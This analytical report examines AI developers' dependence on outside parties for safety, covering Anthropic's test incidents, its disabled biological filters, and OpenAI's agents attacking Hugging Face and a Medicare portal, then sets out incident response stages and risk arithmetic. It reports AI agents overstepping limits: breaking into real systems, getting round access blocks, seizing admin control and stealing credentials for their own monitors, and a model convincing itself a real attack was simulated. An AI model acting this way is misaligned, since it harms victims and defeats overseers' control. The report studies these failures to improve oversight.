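Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that models had reached real organisations during tests linked to Irregular, a contractor that tests how well AI models can hack. Anthropic's case shows that a developer and a tester can each be partly responsible for such an incident.

For these tests, Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Keeping the models away from real targets then depended largely on how the test environment was set up, and the environment that failed was an outside company's.

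In April, Anthropic published an account of how it monitors coding agents inside the company. It now admits that its security work during the spring overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The main dates come from Anthropic's post and from a letter to the company by Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress.

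| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place |
| June | An internal research model is involved in another incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its test transcripts, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
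| 10 August | Casar leads a demand for information |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces changes to its tests and training |
| 2 September | Casar calls the reply insufficient and asks for full answers by 15 September |

### Who was responsible?

Anthropic traces the incidents to a mistake in a third party's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open. The post does not name the company, though Casar's letter refers to Irregular. Anthropic writes that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". On their own, these statements would probably lead a reader to blame the contractor.

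Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic accepts much of the blame, calling the incidents a failure of operational security and admitting that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. This is compatible with its statement about "internal security" if that term means the protection of Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic had still let the safety of its tests depend so heavily on one setting in a network it did not run.

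Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models were also at fault. They were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve an exercise, and they may have explained away evidence that the exercise was real. According to Casar, Anthropic told him that Mythos 5 recognised that one planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The test's design made this easier, since the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Better-behaved models would have made the contractor's mistake less dangerous, and training a model to stop in such a situation is the developer's job.

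To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Three incidents among that many runs is one per 47,000, but that rate means little without knowing how many of the runs could have reached the internet. If all of them could, the models usually stayed within the exercise even when they had a way out. If only 300 could, there was one incident per hundred runs with internet access. thezvi treats all 141,006 as runs with unintended access, while Casar's letter describes them only as runs that Anthropic reviewed. Casar asked which period, models and types of test the figure covers, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents. He did not think the August reply had fully answered him.

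Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outgoing traffic, whether anyone had kept network logs, and who, if anyone, was supposed to read them. The question about logs matters because a developer may assume that its contractor watches the network, while the contractor assumes that the developer will read the transcripts. If neither has a written duty to look, an incident can go unnoticed for a long time. The April incident went unnoticed for about three months. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

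The developer may depend on a tester for evidence as well as for containment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It therefore had to judge its model's behaviour partly from the institute's account.

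In response to the incidents, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", from the "very low but not negligible" it gave in February. It cited recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity tests, but added that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

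### New rules for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them, and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run each test in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the settings before every evaluation.
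- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that the exercise can be solved, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about its surroundings.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

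If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. For its own tests, it also built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a human.

The practices are a clear improvement because they replace an assumption with a stated commitment and add layers of protection behind the network settings. But they still depend mostly on the outside tester, whom Anthropic wants to examine the environment, write down the limits and run the monitor. The post does not describe how Anthropic will check that a tester has done this, or what happens to one that hasn't.

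Several layers run by one organisation may also fail together. Suppose that isolation fails in 1 run in 1,000, and that a monitor misses 1 escape in 10 (again, invented figures). If the failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in 1 run in 10,000. But they may not be independent, because the tester supplies the monitor's list of permitted targets. A tester who enters a real company's address as a practice target could misconfigure both the network and the monitor with one mistake, and the monitor would add almost no protection against that kind of error. A second monitor, run by Anthropic with its own copy of the limits, would be more likely to catch it.

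Anthropic has not yet extended the practices to partners that use Mythos 5 for defensive work without its cyber safeguards, but it says it is developing companion rules for them.

### Fifty thousand people without the filters

Developers pay large numbers of people to rate and write conversations with their models, then train on the results. Anthropic finds many of these workers through outside vendors and relied on those vendors to vet them.

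Anthropic's February risk report gave readers little reason to think about these vendors. Its summary of protections against known chemical and biological weapons listed real-time filters and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions". A reader could fairly conclude that someone had checked each person who used the stronger models without filters.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports from the August risk report that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Only the vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat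 actors". The term apparently refers to the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's policy, individuals or small groups seeking known weapons.

Two separate weaknesses combined here: a setting that was Anthropic's responsibility and weak vetting by the vendors. The setting, meant only for internal use, switched off the blocking filters and stopped the system from recording the conversations they would have flagged. No vendor caused that or could easily have noticed it. The vendors' weak vetting mattered so much because no other safeguard backed it up.

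A simple product shows the difference. Let v be the chance that a vendor lets a dangerous applicant through, and f the chance that the filters then fail to stop that person from getting serious help. The chance that both protections fail is

v × f.

Suppose v is 0.5, which is dreadful vetting, and f is 0.01. The product is then 0.005. Anthropic's error in effect raised f to 1, so the product rose to 0.5, a hundred times higher. With the filters off, the vendors' vetting would have had to be a hundred times better to bring the product back down to 0.005. (The numbers are invented, and v and f would not be fully independent, since someone clever enough to fool a vendor may also be good at getting round a filter.)

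Still, better vetting would have been worthwhile. Some workers need unfiltered models because their job is to attack the safeguards and report what they find, so vetting them is one of the main protections even when everything works as intended. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got such a job at one of its vendors.

Anthropic has handled this kind of dependence more openly elsewhere. In the February inventory, it wrote that all users of Claude Gov, its version for national security work, must hold at least a Secret clearance and work within accredited networks, and that it was not monitoring their use. Readers could see that the protection depended heavily on government vetting and controlled networks. Anthropic could have written an equally short note about the vendors, but it later admitted that the February report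 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### What the review could and could not establish

Because the setting had also disabled the records, Anthropic had to review the raw conversations. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to examine everything the human participants had written during the period. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

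The sample of 30 is the weakest part. If one in ten of the 378 conversations had been real misuse disguised as testing, a random 30 would have missed all of it about 4% of the time. The sample therefore makes 40 or more such conversations unlikely, but it could easily have missed five. Conversations from a malicious worker with a testing job would have been among the 378.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. This is a reasonable argument about single conversations, but 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,700 each. Many workers had that much repeated contact over the eleven months, though they almost certainly used it for ordinary tasks.

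In another failure on the same platforms, a few of the vendors' workers gained access to models beyond their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic's response depended on an outsider, who reported the access in April 2026. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The vendors' workers broke the rules in this case, whereas the missing filters were due to Anthropic turning them off by accident.

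Anthropic then corrected its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and it now considers that the risk at the time was "low". The change is small, but few companies correct a published safety rating. Anthropic also wrote in the August report that the discovery made it think it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a reason for a wider safety margin even where no particular safeguard has failed.

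### How the three cases compare

| | Cloud companies | Outside testing | Data-labelling vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic relied on | Control of buildings and staff | Isolation of the test network | Vetting of workers |
| What Anthropic itself controlled | Its own access to the weights, and its choice of suppliers | The decision to remove filters, and the review of transcripts | The setting that turned off filters and records |
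| How long the problem lasted unnoticed | Not applicable, since the dispute was about scope | About three months for the earliest incident | Eleven months |
| Known result | No theft alleged | Unauthorised access to real systems | No clearly concerning misuse found |
| Change to a published rating | None reported | Part of the reason for a rise to "low" | February's rating corrected to "low" |

In each case Anthropic had trouble seeing what its suppliers were doing. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could verify a cloud company's records of who had approached the company's machines. Casar could not find out whether anyone had kept logs of the test network. The labelling platforms kept the conversations, but the records that should have drawn attention to the dangerous ones did not exist. A developer that relies on a supplier's safeguard needs a way to learn if it stops working, and in the two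 cases where something went wrong, Anthropic found out late.

The importance of an outside safeguard also depended on which other safeguards were running. The vendors' vetting went from a minor protection to nearly the only one when the filters were off. Network isolation became critical when, for a test, Anthropic removed the safeguards against hacking. To see either change, readers would have needed to know which protections would remain if a given supplier failed, and not just who the suppliers were. Anthropic itself did not know this for the labelling platforms.

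The cases differ most in how easily Anthropic could act alone. It could turn the biological filters back on, and it could stop outside hacking tests until the testers had better rules. It can't stop using cloud companies as easily, because most of its business runs on their machines. If one of them proved careless, Anthropic would have to persuade it to improve or move a large part of its computing elsewhere, and the weights would remain exposed in the meantime.

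## Who detects and contains an incident when the developer does not?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems and closed off the route it had used. The intruder was a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks alone), but OpenAI did not realise this until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face was defending itself, and neither company has described an earlier agreement that obliged Hugging Face to help OpenAI. In another case, the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website until OpenAI told it 84 days later.

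### The stages of a response

An incident response has roughly six stages, and outsiders can help with each.

| Stage | What has to happen | Outsiders who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Somebody notices that something is wrong | The organisation under attack, a compute supplier that sees odd traffic, an independent researcher |
| Attribute | Somebody works out whose model is responsible | The victim, a security firm or the police |
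| Contain | Somebody stops the harm from spreading | The victim on its own systems, a compute supplier on rented machines |
| Notify | Those at risk find out | Government agencies and industry bodies that pass on warnings |
| Investigate | Somebody establishes what happened and why | Security firms, government AI institutes, independent evaluators |
| Repair | Engineers close the holes and correct the model | Software vendors, security firms, other developers that have seen the same flaw |

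The stages of incident response overlap, and responders often go back to an earlier one. Attribution tends to need both the victim and the developer, because the victim can see the damage but usually can't tell which model was involved, and the developer has the model's records but may not know that anyone was harmed.

### How the July attack came to light

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access. They could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own systems.

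Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

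An automated system at Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged a break-in that took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. At that point, the company still did not know which model had attacked it.

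OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. (Hugging Face's co-founder dates the first communication to around 20 July in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, perhaps because he did not count a routine customer query.)

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the company's research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left in an outside storage account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then discovered Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face also reported finding the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own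 investigation.

OpenAI therefore found the problem on its systems, but needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect it with the attack. The two companies made the connection almost by accident, while dealing with stolen credentials. It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw the server's name or whether it recognised the name. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have identified the source of the attack three days sooner, before the agents went furthest into OpenAI's systems.

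### Hugging Face could contain only its own end

Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not shut them down, because they ran on OpenAI's machines. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff and their AI tools with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. It is therefore hard to tell how much longer the attack would have lasted without Hugging Face's defences.

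Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not protect OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took control of a group of servers in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. An intruder with these credentials may be able to interfere with the alarms, which is a good reason for someone else to run a second detector.

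Other companies might have noticed the incident earlier. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which starts on 9 July, when the agents were still moving through other parties' infrastructure. That day, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and later used it to launch the attack. Modal has confirmed that nobody compromised the platform itself. But a supplier that had noticed the hijacked application on 9 July could have removed the agents' launch point two days before they broke into Hugging Face. As with SpaceX and Anthropic, the supplier would first have had to tell harmful work from ordinary work on a customer's machine.

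AI companies also unintentionally hindered Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own hardware instead. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, but only after the most urgent work was over. METR encountered the same kind of filter during its investigation, until OpenAI removed the filter.

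### The outside investigators

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike early in its response to assist its lawyers and validate key findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

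Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the researchers fairly generous access, twice inviting them back and providing more data to address gaps they had pointed out.

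The terms still limited what the researchers could tell the public. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The researchers could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR could describe the terms and say whether important redactions remained.

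METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A standing duty on developers to admit investigators would ease that pressure, because access would not depend on an invitation.

METR also had a narrower scope than it would like. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

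Some outsiders investigated uninvited. In September, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly.

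This is what outsiders did at each stage of the July incident, and what the companies have published about any earlier duty to do it:

| Stage | What outsiders did | Earlier duty to help |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems | None described |
| Attribute | Hugging Face matched credentials and server names with OpenAI on 20 July | None described |
| Contain | Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced credentials | None described |
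| Notify | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement | It promised to contact affected parties "as required", without citing a specific law or contract |
| Investigate | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood examined the evidence | METR's terms date from 29 July; the start of CrowdStrike's contract is not public |
| Repair | JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches | None described, though a software vendor may owe its customers support |

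Private contracts may contain more than this, but most of the outside help is easy to explain without them. Hugging Face wanted to protect its business, and JFrog wanted to fix its product. A developer can't expect the same help from a victim that has weaker defences or doesn't know it is a victim.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government portal, which researchers use for aggregate Medicare statistics, denied it some information. The agent got around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said it was not believed to have accessed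 personal information.

OpenAI found the break-in during the review of its models' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from government documents released in November. OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using a public inbox for tip-offs. Somebody saw the message the next day, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

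OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the problem and at least another 29 to report it. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". His government then took more than a week to pass the message to the people who needed it. It has since set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, and its signals intelligence agency is helping with a forensic investigation.

The delay probably did little harm, since the portal held no sensitive data. But a warning about a hospital system or a power grid could have gone to the same inbox. The deadlines in the American state laws would not have prevented such a delay, because they cover reports to state authorities rather than to a foreign victim.

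OpenAI published its plan for better incident response on 26 August, about two weeks after it logged the Medicare access and two weeks before it told the government. The plan includes deciding who has authority to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for sending them.

### What the standing agreements promise

Developers have several public arrangements with governments and with one another. The main ones date from 2024 and 2025, and their published terms mostly concern testing and information.

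| Arrangement | What the parties agreed to | Does it promise help in an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements of Anthropic and OpenAI with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (August 2024) | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint safety research | Nothing public; testing and research only |
| OpenAI's memorandum with the UK government (July 2025) | Among other things, sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute; voluntary and not legally binding | Nothing public; information exchange |
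| Frontier Model Forum's agreement among its member companies (March 2025) | Sharing information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Nothing public; information exchange |
| AI playbook of the US cybersecurity agency CISA (January 2025) | Voluntary sharing of information on AI security incidents, with a description of how the agency may coordinate a response | Describes help, but does not guarantee it |

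Later or unpublished terms may go further, so the table cannot show that no developer has a firm promise of help.

Testing agreements can still help in an emergency, because an institute that has tested a model has staff who understand it and know whom to call at the company. In 2025, the American institute found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The Medicare notice shows how much slower things can be without a working contact. But reporting flaws found in an agreed test, as the institute did, is easier than helping to contain a model that has already escaped.

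The Frontier Model Forum's agreement could help with attribution if one company recognised another's model in an attack. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, the victim in July, which had not signed it. A government department in Canberra would not be a signatory either. Anyone can read a public disclosure, and OpenAI's seems to have prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own test incidents.

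### Turning an expectation into a commitment

An outside organisation's willingness to help commits it to very little. A developer could depend on that help only if the two settled several practical matters before an incident.

First, each side needs to know whom to call. Each needs a named team that answers at any hour, and a backup in case it doesn't. The team must also be able to reach decision-makers, since an official who reads an email promptly is of little help if they can't get the prime minister's office to read it.

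They also need to agree on response times that suit the speed of the threat. The agents got their first look inside a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and had a key to the company's private network by 20:18, less than 16 hours later. A security firm that promised to send an analyst within 24 hours could have met that deadline and still arrived too late. OpenAI now aims to notify its own staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An outside responder would have to act about as quickly to contain an attack rather than just investigate it.

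Responders need authority as well as speed. Hugging Face had no power over OpenAI's test runs, and METR needed OpenAI's permission for every dataset. A useful agreement would specify who may suspend an account, isolate a server or demand that a test stop, what evidence they need, and what happens if the developer objects. Without those terms, an outside responder may spend the first hours of an emergency asking lawyers what it is allowed to do.

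Someone has to pay for outside incident response. Security firms sell retainers, which customers pay in advance to have responders available. Public institutes and small non-profits have other work, and several incidents at once could overwhelm them. METR could analyse July's records only because the company it was investigating donated a large amount of computing. If developers paid into a fund beforehand, help would be more dependable and perhaps more independent.

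Finally, the parties have to rehearse. They could stage a mock attack in which the developer's logs are missing, the usual contact is on holiday and the victim is in another country. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. It learned this when commercial filters locked it out during an incident, but an afternoon's exercise with realistic attack logs would probably have shown the same need.

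## When may an outside commitment be counted in a safety margin?

A promise of outside help lowers risk only if somebody keeps it when it matters. A developer can fairly count some commitments in its safety margin, mainly services that run every day and that it can inspect, such as guarding a building. An emergency stop or an offer of help in a crisis will rarely qualify, because it depends on several uncertain steps all succeeding, which is less likely than any one of them succeeding.

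### What has to be true of the commitment

None of the frameworks or laws described so far sets conditions for counting a third-party safeguard. The six conditions below are inferred from the ways outside protection can fail.

| Condition | How a commitment might fail it |
|---|---|
| It binds the other party | A data-centre owner claims a right to take back its chips, as Musk did, but has no duty to use it |
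| It covers the harm in question | A security company has agreed to deal with intruders, but the danger comes from the developer's own model |
| The other party would learn of the harm in time | The owner can see how much power the machines draw, but not what the model is writing |
| It would choose to act | Stopping the model would cost the owner its biggest customer |
| Its action would work | A thief is already running a copy of the weights somewhere else |
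| It cannot withdraw without enough notice | The supplier can leave in 30 days, and a replacement takes 90 |

A commitment needs all six. The strictest contract is worthless in an emergency that the other party never hears about.

The commitment must also reduce harm, not just provide compensation for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes risk transfer from what it calls mitigation, because shifting a risk to someone else does not itself make harm less likely or less severe. A clause that makes a testing contractor pay for any damage is a risk transfer. It may make the contractor more careful, but the payment itself does not prevent or reduce the damage.

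In safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" must either accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe. A developer that hires someone else to run a safeguard presumably remains the risk owner.

### A test from foreign investment

American officials have long had to decide which corporate promises they can rely on. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. It can clear a risky deal if the companies accept conditions, such as barring the new owner from seeing certain data.

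Under the U.S. Code, the committee may accept such an agreement only if it determines that the agreement resolves the security concerns. It has to consider whether the terms are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to let officials verify compliance, and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement.

The same statute sets out how the promise is monitored and enforced. For each agreement, officials must keep a written plan that covers who will monitor it, how, how often, and what they will do if the companies don't cooperate. An independent monitor must not owe a fiduciary duty to the companies. The agreement binds whoever later takes over the business. If a company breaks it, the committee can impose penalties, ask a court for an order, or, for the next five years, make the company submit its new deals for review. CFIUS also often makes a company appoint a security officer, and expects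 that officer to be available to meet officials without colleagues present.

Incentives also matter because they affect whether the other party would choose to act. In a 2020 speech, a Department of Justice official explained that the department asks how each obligation would work in practice, given what the parties want from the deal. If it has reason to believe a company will break an agreement, it won't sign one and hope that monitoring catches every breach.

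Even so, companies break these agreements. In April 2020, the Department of Justice recommended that regulators revoke the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary, partly because the company had broken a 2007 agreement. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) mentions a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, the largest that CFIUS had imposed at the time. Officials also have more agreements to monitor. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the number had risen roughly fourfold in a decade, while MLex (2026) reported that inspections had fallen back to their historical range in 2025 after a surge. A commitment that deserved credit when it was signed may deserve less later if nobody has inspected the company's compliance since.

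In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official applies the test to the White House accord of September 2026. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits. The official writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The accord also does not change the companies' commercial incentives.

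The test is a good checklist for AI developers, but they are in a different position from CFIUS, which can respond to a weak promise by recommending that the president block the deal. A developer needs the chips, and it also benefits from judging its supplier favourably, because that lowers its own stated risk.

The test also works better for safeguards that operate all the time than for those needed only in a crisis. Officials mostly verify things a company does continuously, such as keeping certain people out of a database. A developer can likewise check on any day whether a guard is at the door or a test network is cut off from the internet. But it can't check whether a landlord would switch off its best customer in a crisis, because the landlord has never had to decide. Verifying that a supplier complies with its contract also doesn't show that it would notice a catastrophe in time.

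### How 80% effective becomes 24%

Take the risk that remains after the developer's own safeguards, and let

- d be the chance that the outside party detects the danger in time
- a be the chance that it acts, given that it has detected the danger
- e be the chance that its action works, given that it acts.

It prevents the harm only if all three happen, so

residual risk = risk after own safeguards × (1 − d × a × e).

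In an invented example, a developer's own safeguards leave a 1.0 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year, and the developer will accept at most 0.5 in 1,000. A data-centre owner offers an emergency stop that it advertises as 80% effective. The stop seems to cut the risk to 0.2 in 1,000, well within the limit.

But the 80% is only e, the chance that the stop works after somebody has decided to use it. Suppose the owner would notice half of all emergencies in time (d = 0.5) and act on 60% of those it noticed (a = 0.6). The stop then prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the harm. The residual risk is 0.76 in 1,000, about 50% above the limit.

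In this example, perfect equipment (e = 1) would lower the risk only to 0.70, and a contract that made the owner always act on what it saw (a = 1) would lower it to 0.60. Both together would lower it to exactly 0.50, which meets the limit but leaves no margin, because the owner would still miss half of all emergencies. To create a margin, the developer would have to help the owner see more of them or reduce the underlying risk.

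The formula holds only if the commitment covers every part of the risk. If 40% of the risk came from stolen weights running on other people's machines, the stop would reduce only the other 60%. It would prevent 24% of that, or about 14% of the total, leaving a residual risk of about 0.86.

The formula also assumes that the commitment lasts all year. If the supplier leaves on 30 days' notice and the developer needs 90 days to replace it, the developer has no outside protection for 60 days. The stop would then prevent about 20% of the harm that year instead of 24%, assuming emergencies are equally likely every day. They may be more likely during the gap, since a thief who heard about it would wait for it.

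### When one cause defeats both protections

Even 24% is probably too generous. The outside party matters only in emergencies that have got past the developer's own safeguards, and those are likely to be harder to notice. A network owner that spots half of all strange events may spot far fewer of those the developer's monitors have missed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. In their example, each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, and disaster requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. Dung and Mai compared techniques for training AI models to be safe and did not study suppliers, but the same arithmetic applies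 to safeguards that suppliers run.

In the invented example, suppose that half of the remaining risk comes from causes that would also disable the outside stop. The stop then prevents none of the harm in that half and 24% of the harm in the other, or 12% overall. The residual risk rises from 0.76 to 0.88 in 1,000.

Some shared causes of failure are technical. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors that were supposed to catch them, so an outside monitor that relied on the same sensors might have failed along with OpenAI's own. A supplier's monitor might also use an AI model similar to the developer's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. It also describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents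 using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs shared many failures despite the variety of models. Two companies could therefore buy monitors from different vendors and still miss the same attack.

Other common causes are commercial. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay a "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe, among the conditions that could make many techniques fail at once. This could easily apply to a landlord, because a model profitable enough for its developer to ignore a warning is probably earning the landlord a good deal too.

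An outside responder might also promise the same help to too many customers. Suppose a security company has three emergency teams and has promised one to each of ten developers. Every developer can truthfully report that a team is on call, but if a flaw in widely used software hits all ten in the same week, seven won't get a team.

However, an outside safeguard can be worth more than another internal filter if it fails in different conditions from the developer's own safeguards. Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer such a safeguard to a more reliable technique that fails in the same conditions as the others. An outside party may have different staff, equipment and motives. For example, a landlord's crude network meter could catch a theft that all the developer's more sophisticated monitors had missed. A developer that wants credit for this independence should have to explain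 where it comes from.

### Why nobody knows the inputs

A developer can rarely put trustworthy numbers into the formula. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well even technical safeguards work in the real world. Developers build and release models so quickly that safeguards are hard to test under realistic conditions, and attackers keep changing their methods. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes developers testing safeguards separately and together, but some had only begun to explore how to turn those tests into estimates of residual risk.

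Outside commitments are even harder to assess because the developer needs a supplier's permission to test the supplier's safeguards, whereas it can attack its own filter as often as it likes.

Detection is the easiest of the three to measure, because the two companies can stage mock emergencies. Suppose they stage 20 and the owner notices 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is then about 27% to 73%. If the other two inputs are right, the residual risk in the example is between about 0.65 and 0.87. Twenty mock emergencies would therefore be enough to show that this stop can't bring the risk within the limit, but too few to show precisely how much it helps.

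The chance that a company will act is much harder to estimate. In a drill, everybody knows that the customer won't lose its service, the owner won't lose its rent, and nobody will sue. A company can sincerely say that it would cut off the service and then hesitate when the losses would be real. There are few real cases to learn from, and a new owner or a new contract could make those irrelevant.

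### A bank may not plan on a rescue

Other fields, such as banking, have also had to decide how to treat help that may not come. Under the US federal rule in eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019), bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, among others, must explain how they could go through bankruptcy within a reasonable time without serious harm to the country's financial stability.

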